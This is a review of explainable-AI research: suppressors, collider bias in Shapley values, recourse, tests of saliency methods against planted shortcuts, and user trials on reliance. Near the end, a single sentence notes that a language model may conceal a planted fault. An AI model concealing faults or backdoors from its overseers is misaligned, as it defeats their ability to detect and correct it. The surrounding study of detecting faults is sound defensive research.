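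*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the case. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on the measure used for cats and dogs, and logistic regression scored 0.77. The team chose logistic regression because they could not inspect the network for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again, along with lower predicted risks for patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors can remove such a pattern from an additive model by editing the curve.

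People often cite this case in favour of interpretable models, and it shows that a readable model can reveal a dangerous pattern. The rule accurately described both the model and the data, but the doctors knew how hospitals treat asthma and so recognized the danger.

Asthma was associated with survival, so it was not a suppressor. An explanation that highlighted it would have passed the test of statistical association but still misled anyone who took it to mean that asthma protects people, which is why an association is not enough for decisions about treatment.

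### Methods that take account of the data

Stefan Haufe and others proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, known as the Pattern method. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

In the two-feature example, the covariance for $X_2$ is 0.78 × 0.8 − 0.62, which is zero. The method still describes the model to some extent, because it uses the model's output instead of the true target. In the simulation with 8-by-8 images, it was among the methods with nearly perfect scores.

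*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to additive models by relating each feature's curve to the output, and applied it to criminal records and hospital patient data. In slides from 2026, Clark, Wilming and colleagues distinguish several roles a feature can play in predicting patients' deaths. Some features are uninformative but help the model as suppressors. Others predict death on their own but have little effect in the full model, and some are slightly informative but the model uses them in the opposite direction. A doctor who looked only at the original curves could misread all of these.

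*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposed PatternLocal for more complex models. It takes the linear model that LIME or a similar method fits near a particular case, then measures how each feature varies with that linear model's output across nearby training examples.

The tests of PatternLocal used 64-by-64 images containing shapes made of four blocks. Some versions had smoothed background noise. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing makes pixels outside a shape correlate with pixels inside it, which turns the outside pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when shapes could move and rotate against a smoothed background, it was no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors do well on these images because the shapes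 have sharp outlines. They failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear.

PatternLocal needs representative training data near each case, and it assumes that the same feature means roughly the same thing in every example. That assumption is reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard angle but not for ordinary photographs, where the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next. Gjølbye and colleagues say its results should be treated as suggestive rather than definitive.

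### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe take a different approach, which uses knowledge of what causes what. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it.

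But breakfast does affect what a glucose reading means. A reading of 130 implies about a 99% probability of diabetes after a breakfast with 25 grams of carbohydrate, but less than 0.1% after one with 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. For a given glucose reading, more carbohydrate therefore makes diabetes less likely, and observational Shapley values give large breakfasts a negative score. A careless reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

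Statisticians call this collider bias. Glucose is a collider because both diabetes and breakfast affect it. Two unrelated causes become associated when we compare only cases with the same value of their common effect. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in a simulated example with body mass index. A high index was associated with diabetes, but its Shapley values suggested that it lowered the risk, because the calculation held blood-sugar measurements fixed.

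Their alternative, cc-Shapley, is based on what would happen if someone set the other features to particular values instead of observing them. Setting the glucose level by hand would break its links with breakfast and diabetes, so glucose would no longer create an association between the two. Breakfast then gets a score of zero. The method still uses breakfast to interpret glucose, but it gives the credit to glucose.

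Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each and looked at how the weight of one feature changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature was mostly a collider, observing it often changed the weight a lot, but setting it barely changed the weight.

Using cc-Shapley requires knowing or estimating which features affect which. In the linear simulations, an algorithm could infer this from the data, but in general it requires expert knowledge. The method also has to fit two models for every feature and every combination of other features, which is impractical when there are many features. For now, it is more useful for demonstrating what is missing from ordinary SHAP values than for analyzing large datasets.

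### Advice on what to change

Recourse means changing one's own features so as to obtain a better decision, as opposed to contesting the decision as wrong. A counterfactual explanation seems to offer exactly this, but it describes a different input to the model, not an action. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera explain the difference in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), with a bank that approves applicants if

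$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \ge 225{,}000$$

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only 200,000. A counterfactual that changes only the salary would raise it to $100,000. But suppose people save 30% of any extra salary. If the applicant's salary rises to $85,000, savings rise to $28,000, and the total is 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is then enough, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual, which leaves out the effect of salary on savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and use a causal model to predict what else each action would change.

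This solves only part of the problem, because an action can change the model's output without changing the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts flu from symptoms, and a patient takes medicine to stop coughing. The predicted probability of flu falls, but the patient is as ill as before. In Haufe's two-feature example, no change to $X_1$ or $X_2$ could affect the target, because the target influences $X_1$, not the other way round.

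Whether this matters depends on what the person wants. An applicant who only needs the loan may be content to open a savings account if that changes the decision. But if people with savings accounts repay more often only because they are more careful with money, opening one won't make this applicant more likely to repay. The bank then lends to someone as risky as before, and the applicant may end up with a debt they can't afford. A doctor who uses a model to choose a treatment cares only about the outcome, so advice that changes only the prediction doesn't help.

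To tell these cases apart, people need to know which features cause the outcome. Haufe and colleagues cite a result by Karimi and others that guaranteeing recourse generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model behind the data. Observational data alone can't provide this, so Karimi and colleagues also developed methods that work with partial knowledge. Someone who gives advice based on a counterfactual should at least say whether the advice is meant to change the decision or the outcome.

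### Conditions for valid scientific conclusions

People can still learn about the world from a model if they choose a question it can be used to answer. Timo Freiesleben and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. Researchers first express their question as a quantity that depends on the distribution of the data, such as the average outcome for patients with a given blood pressure. They then show that a perfect predictor would be enough to calculate it. Finally, they estimate it from the trained model and data, and work out how large the error could be, including the error caused by the trained model's imperfections.

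The second step rules out many common conclusions. Even a perfect predictor of pneumonia deaths wouldn't show what would happen if hospitals sent asthma patients home, because it describes deaths under the treatment patients actually received. Answering that question requires an experiment or assumptions about causes.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Fiona Ewald and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to measures of importance. It distinguishes features that are informative on their own from features that add information to the others. When features are correlated, permutation importance doesn't reliably detect either kind, because shuffling creates unrealistic cases. Researchers can test whether a feature adds information by retraining the model without it and comparing the errors, and whether it is informative on its own by training a model on that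 feature alone.

Together, the two tests identify the suppressor in Haufe's example. Accuracy falls from 95% to 84% without $X_2$, so it adds information, but a model that uses only $X_2$ is right only half the time. Neither test requires an explanation algorithm, though retraining large models can take a lot of compute.

Allen and colleagues add that a finding must hold up on new data. Many methods return a result even when there is nothing to find. For example, an algorithm set to sort patients into five groups will produce five groups even if the data contain no real groups. Researchers can guard against this by selecting important features on one part of the data, building a model from those features, and testing its predictions on the rest. But another random split may select different features, and it is often unclear how accurate the model must be to confirm the finding.

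Researchers also check stability by repeating the analysis on many random subsets of the data and keeping the features selected most often. This helps remove chance findings, but Allen and colleagues stress that a stable finding can still be wrong. A linear model that fits the data badly may select the same wrong features every time. A suppressor can also be stable, because it improves predictions in every subset. When several features are strongly correlated, a method that picks one of them at random may make all of them look unstable, even if they matter.

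Exploratory analysis can be less strict, since an analyst who sees a high SHAP value can plot the feature against the target in a few minutes. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that an explanation highlights and that are also statistically related to the target. This removes suppressors, but it would also discard the two genes that predict a disease only in combination. An analyst who suspects such combinations would do better to list the features that this filter would discard separately and test them together. Haufe and colleagues would go further and have researchers develop explanation methods by starting from what users need to know instead of from an algorithm.

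### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for ideas that strong players might not know yet, and tested whether people could use the ideas they extracted.

They searched the network's internal activity for directions that separated the moves AlphaZero preferred from worse alternatives, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions with the same concept. They also discarded concepts that they could describe well using patterns from human games.

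Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves for some of these positions, all four did better on new positions than they had at the start. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a concept, because the grandmasters had to find good moves in positions they hadn't seen.

The study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from studying AlphaZero's moves in general, rather than from the particular concepts. Chess also suits this kind of discovery unusually well. Its rules are completely known, AlphaZero can generate as many games as it needs, and anyone can test a proposed move by playing on from it. A medical researcher who finds a pattern in hospital records has to run a new study to learn whether it holds.

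## Whether explanations find faults: tests on models with known defects

Scientists rarely know in advance what an explanation should reveal, so researchers who study debugging deliberately train models with known faults. For example, they might stamp a hospital's name on every X-ray from one group of patients, train a network on the images, and confirm that it relies on the stamp. A good explanation should then reveal that reliance. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, where an attribution is a heatmap marking the pixels with the highest scores.

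### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. In both tests, the researchers measured how closely the heatmaps resembled those of the properly trained network.

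When the network's weights were randomized, the plain gradient's heatmap changed a great deal, and so did that of GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps look nearly the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so a developer can't use them to debug the network.

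The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were mixed. After the top layers were randomized, the scores had almost no correlation with the original ones, but a person could still see the bird from the test picture in the heatmaps. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, so the shapes in the picture remain visible whatever the gradient is. The heatmaps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector.

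Passing these tests shows only that a heatmap depends on the model, not that it is correct. Whether a method fails may also depend on the task. *Sanity Checks* mostly used pictures of a single object, where marking the object looks right for any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in each picture and trained different networks to recognize different ones. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps looked different from those it produced for a random network.

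### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in the training data, the network and the test images, and ran 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They scored the similarity between two heatmaps, with 1 meaning identical.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | put all birds against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | most methods highlighted the background |
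| Wrong labels | flipped 10% of the training labels | a mislabelled picture had much the same heatmap as when its label was right (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Damaged weights | reset the upper layers to random numbers | guided backpropagation and several related methods barely changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other subjects | heatmaps often looked normal, though most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

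The network trained with misleading backgrounds could tell sky from forest 97% of the time in pictures without any animals, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal heatmap with all the importance on the background, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second standard. But that standard gave more weight to whatever the method's own heatmap highlighted when the background appeared alone, so it partly measures whether a method is consistent with itself.

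The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With either the gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models.

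Testers firmly rejected the models with the other faults, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They were least certain about the background fault, where they most needed an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues note that people who know less about a subject than these testers knew about dogs might rely on heatmaps more. All the testers saw heatmaps, so we can't tell from the study how much the heatmaps helped.

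### Faults the tester does not know about

In practice, a developer often has no idea what the fault might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and added one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The network had to sort the hand X-rays by bone age, and the signal was added to those of children who had not reached puberty.

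The study tested four attribution methods by comparing heatmaps from faulty and sound networks. These are the similarity scores for three of the methods when the signal was a tag on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty network on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| sound network on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
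| faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods can find a tag if the tester looks at tagged images (first row), but they also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it (second row). For the dog pictures, the gradient's heatmap resembled the tag more closely for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even on blurred images.

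The last row represents a tester who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for both networks, so a tester using it would have had no warning. The other methods' heatmaps were only weakly similar between the two networks, which makes the paper's negative conclusion less clear-cut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious correlations. But a difference between two networks' explanations helps only a tester who has a sound network for comparison, and it doesn't show what the fault is.

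The study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. A method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction returned more examples with the planted signal when the network was faulty, but only if the tester started with an image that contained the signal.

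Finally, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. The researchers warned a random half about possible spurious signals. Unwarned people gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, so explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Among warned people, only TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

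### Why a suspicion makes such a difference

A tester who suspects a tag can collect tagged images and check whether the heatmaps mark the tag, ideally repeating the check on a sound network. Without that suspicion, the tester has to come across a tagged image by chance. If 1% of images carry the tag, a tester who looks at ten heatmaps has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one tagged image.

The tester must then notice the mark and recognize it as a fault. People are good at inventing reasons for what they see. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, a data scientist noticed the planted jump at age 38 but decided that it made sense.

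Reliance on a blurred background is even harder to detect, because a heatmap shows which pixels matter but not what about them matters. A highlighted background could mean that the network relies on the trees, their colour or the blur. Someone who already suspects the blur can sharpen the picture and see whether the prediction changes, but the heatmap itself gives no reason to try this.

### Bright watermarks and useless columns

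The false alarms fit Clark and colleagues' finding that heatmaps of watermarked cat and dog images highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without it. The researchers tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, which is related to guided backpropagation. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The scores for that area were highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

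Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had low numbers and dark pixels high ones. The pictures still contained the same information, and new networks trained on them were just as accurate. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. A method's scores can depend on the brightness scale because of its formula. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies by the difference between a pixel and the baseline, so with a baseline of all zeros, any pixel stored as zero gets a score of zero.

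In a second experiment, they darkened photographs of animals and lightened photographs of vehicles. For every method except deconvolution, brighter test photographs led to higher scores for lightness, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

The study used one standard type of network and default settings, and did not check whether the cats and dogs received more importance than the watermark.

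Tables have no bright edges, so they avoid this problem. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) simulated tables with 20 features and three classes, where only five or six features affected the class. The effects were linear in one task, curved in another, and came mostly from pairs of features in the third. Katakam trained neural networks on the data and compared four common methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG, which filters each gradient using the gradients of the training examples.

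The first number in each cell is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the true importances. The second is the share of importance that the method assigned to useless features.

| Method | Linear | Curved | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
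| Gradient × Input | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |

LIME did well on the linear task because it fits a linear formula. On the third task it was little better than spreading importance evenly over all 20 features, which would give 70% of it to the useless ones.

The new method led on most of these measures, but the test favours it. Katakam defined true importance by multiplying each feature's deviation from its average by a gradient, much as AGOP-IxG does. The definition also uses the formula that generated the data, not the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the networks memorized every training label, including those changed by random noise, so they may have used some of the useless features, and a method that correctly reported this would score lower.

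Katakam's conclusion that no method is best everywhere rests mainly on a second test, which used real data on incomes and credit card defaults. It replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The five methods differed by less than 0.01 on the resulting score, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. On that data, replacing a few top-ranked features slightly raised accuracy for four of the methods, probably because the retrained networks could use other features that carried the same information.

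### The watermark on the horses

The best-known success involves a fault that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that applies a linear rule to statistics of small image patches. They scored almost the same on horses (81.6% and 80.5% average precision, respectively), so the test results did not reveal a problem.

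The LRP heatmaps revealed a fault in the Fisher vector model. For some horse pictures, its heatmap was concentrated on a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this watermark, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When the researchers removed it from a horse picture, the model no longer recognized the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the watermark had almost no effect on the neural network.

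Several things made this fault easy to find. The watermark was small and visible, and anyone could tell that it had nothing to do with horses. It was common enough that a person who looks at ten horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing the watermark at least once. The researchers could also compare the heatmaps with those of a second model, which highlighted the horse and rider.

Clark and colleagues suspect that LRP may have marked the watermark because it stood out. The second model's heatmap is some evidence against this, but the comparison is weaker because the researchers used different versions of LRP for the two models. The edited pictures are much stronger evidence, because they show that the model relied on the watermark regardless of why LRP highlighted it. A heatmap can therefore be useful for finding possible faults to test, even if it is unreliable as proof of them.

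Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a fault they had missed when they looked through the heatmaps by hand. They developed SpRAy, a procedure that sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups with similar patterns. For pictures of aeroplanes, it revealed that the neural network relied partly on the padding added to make each image square. This padding was usually plain blue because it continued the sky. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. A person still has to work out what each group means, but SpRAy makes a rare pattern much harder to overlook.

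Newer methods also use comparisons across many cases. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by importance and uses statistical tests to compare several models' rankings over a whole dataset. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examines classifiers that use both a picture and a text. Its method flags a prediction if the balance between the two is unusual compared with a set of reference cases. The method flagged every case with a shortcut planted in the picture and 73.8% of those with one in the text, with no false alarms. The test was small, starting with only 10 or 15 cases in each group.

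Attributions can also reflect how strong a fault is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the training pictures in one class, then tested the network on pictures of ships with the same patch. As the share rose, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. The researchers knew where to look, so the test shows only that attributions can confirm a suspected fault.

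### Changing the suspected feature

Before the 2022 experiment could test any explanation, Adebayo and colleagues had to establish which networks were faulty. They did this without explanations, by adding the signal to images and counting how often the prediction switched to the class that the signal marked:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\bigl[f(x_{\text{signal}}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

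Here $x_{\text{signal}}$ is image $x$ with the signal added, and $j$ is the class it marks. They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. With 100 images, more than 85 predictions switch for a typical faulty network and fewer than 10 for a sound one. The heatmap similarities of 0.65 and 0.56 for the same kinds of network are much harder to tell apart. The direct test also works for blur.

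*Hide and Seek* (2026) judges attributions against a similar measure. It plants a shortcut in from 0% to 100% of the training images and measures the difference in accuracy between clean images and images with the shortcut. In the cats and dogs experiment, too, a fall in accuracy revealed that the networks relied on the watermark when the heatmaps could not.

If someone already suspects a feature, it is therefore better to change it and measure the effect, since an explanation adds little at that point. The edit may introduce new artefacts, such as a visible patch where the watermark used to be, so it helps to make the same edit to pictures without the watermark. When the columns of a table depend on each other, it is safer to retrain the model without the suspected column. A change in the output also doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut, because the model may use it as a suppressor,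 to cancel noise in other features. Developers still need explanations or some other source of ideas to decide which features to test.

### Faithfulness scores and their conflicts

When a model has no planted fault, researchers often compare explanation methods by how faithful they are to the model. Sarpong and Commey describe the two usual tests. Deletion removes features from the input, starting with the most important, and the prediction should fall quickly if the explanation is faithful. Insertion starts with an empty input and adds features in the same order, and the prediction should rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the prediction as features are removed or added.

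An image has a value at every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else, such as black, grey or random noise. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network. They found that the choice of replacement considerably changed the methods' ranking under deletion and could determine which came first.

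They prove that the conflict exists even for linear models. Take the model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first (3 against 1), while Gradient × Input ranks $x_2$ first (5 against 3). If the test replaces a feature with zero, the output changes by 3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, which matches the order from Gradient × Input. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average change is 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, which matches the gradient's order. Each method is correct on one test, and the tests can't determine which question a user wants answered.

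Insertion gave more stable rankings because its score depended mostly on images very unlike the network's training data. Picard and colleagues found that such images contributed 80% of the score, since the test starts with an image that contains only the replacement. This is a problem because methods then score well mainly by quickly making the picture look normal again. None of the existing replacements the team tried both removed the information in a region and kept the image realistic. The network even made confident predictions for many images that contained only the replacement.

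A high score is weaker evidence still when a method has been designed to achieve it. The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimizes the insertion and deletion curves. This suits a user who wants to know which pixels change the output most under that exact procedure, but a high score doesn't show that the method would help someone find a watermark. As Haufe and colleagues point out, deletion also rewards methods for highlighting suppressors. These may need no correction.

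### What planted faults leave out

Planted faults are usually stronger and simpler than natural ones. The 2022 study used only networks that switched to the marked class more than 85% of the time, whereas a real model may rely on a shortcut for a few patients and on proper evidence for the rest. A method that misses strong faults will probably miss weak ones too, but one that finds strong faults may still miss weak ones. Researchers also tend to plant faults that appear at a specific place in the image, such as tags and patches, which heatmaps are best suited to show.

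The score assumes that the ideal explanation marks only the tag. That is reasonable if the network ignores everything else, but a network that switches class 85% of the time may still use the bones in the X-ray, and a method that correctly marked both would then lose points. The "sound" networks may also have faults, since the researchers checked them only for the signals they had planted.

These experiments, including the user studies by Adebayo and colleagues, also don't cover repairing the model. For that, a developer has to decide whether a highlighted feature is really a problem, change the data or the model, and check that the new model doesn't rely on another shortcut. Finding planted faults in language models requires other methods, because the fault may lie in what the model has learned to conceal rather than in any part of the input.

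Some natural faults are not confined to one part of an image. The 2022 paper cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner can affect every pixel, so there is no tag for a heatmap to mark or a developer to cut out. A developer who suspected the scanner could still compare the network's accuracy on patients with and without fractures who were scanned on the same machine.

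## Trials of whether explanations help people predict, decide and catch errors

Doctors and fraud analysts who use a finished model have to decide the case at hand and, unlike developers, can't retrain the model to test what an explanation suggests. Trials with such users measure three outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they make better decisions, and whether they notice when the model is wrong. People can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, someone might learn to predict which applicants a bank's model will refuse but be unable to tell which refusals are mistakes.

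### What explanations add to a prediction

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people classified cases and each answer was right or wrong. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help did better than about 70% of those without it.

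That doesn't show that the explanations helped, because an accurate prediction is useful on its own. Haag therefore also compared people who saw a prediction and an explanation with people who saw only the prediction. Those who saw an explanation did better by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This means the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those without one.

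Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

Davis and colleagues recommend the same comparison for individual trials, with people randomly assigned to the two groups. They also recommend measuring the model's accuracy on its own, because explanations can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the model's.

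Much of the medical evidence doesn't compare AI with explanations to the same AI without them. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies found that explained AI improved diagnosis, but most compared doctors' performance before and after they received it. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that provided heatmaps along with its diagnosis, but the whole improvement could have come from the diagnosis rather than the heatmaps.

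A broader review of clinical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found more mixed results. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

Researchers can also separate the two effects within one person. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's answers to pattern puzzles after they saw the AI's suggestion, and again after they saw an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers stayed at 34% after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 65% to 62%. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm from the explanations.

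### Predicting what the model will do

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They asked 32 students to predict how models would classify film reviews and people's incomes, before and after the students studied explanations. In one test, the students predicted the output for new cases without seeing explanations of those cases, because an explanation can reveal the answer.

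Of the five methods, only LIME clearly helped with the income data, raising the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. A method based on similar training examples helped them predict how a model would respond to an altered input. Most other combinations of method and task showed no clear benefit, and the students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

An auditor might need to predict a model's output, but most users can read it off the screen. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that how well people predict an AI's output with an explanation doesn't show how well they will decide with its help. Liao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that this is partly because people making decisions need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, which prediction tests don't measure.

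In the first experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,250 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did when doing so would have helped them.

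The experiment also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Although a readable model's behaviour was easier to predict, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms.

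### Accepting wrong advice

Average accuracy can rise even if people get no better at catching errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and a person accepts its advice 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The person gets 68 cases right: 64 by accepting good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. If an explanation makes the person accept 90% of the advice, the total rises to 74, although the person catches 2 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 4. If the AI were right in only 40 cases, the same change would lower the total from 44 to 42.

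Gagan Bansal and colleagues also found, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw explanations. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further.

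Explanations written as fluent text can have the same effect. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the screening of entries for a global health competition in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers assessed 48 entries. Some had no AI help, some saw pass or fail recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

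The written reasons made people follow the recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. The paper also reports signs that the reasons led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential. In a later version, which iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons.

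The tone of a written explanation may also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among people who saw explanations written to persuade.

A more serious test is whether explanations protect experts from a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted areas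 irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only predictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped a little, but they prevented at most part of the damage. Two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to treat an odd heatmap as a sign of a fault. The same was true of the testers in Adebayo and colleagues' studies who had received no warning.

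An explanation can lead people to rely on a model too little as well as too much, because they may reject good advice when they think they understand it. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. The employees overruled a readable model more often than an unreadable one and made worse decisions as a result.

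### Two trials with professional fraud analysts

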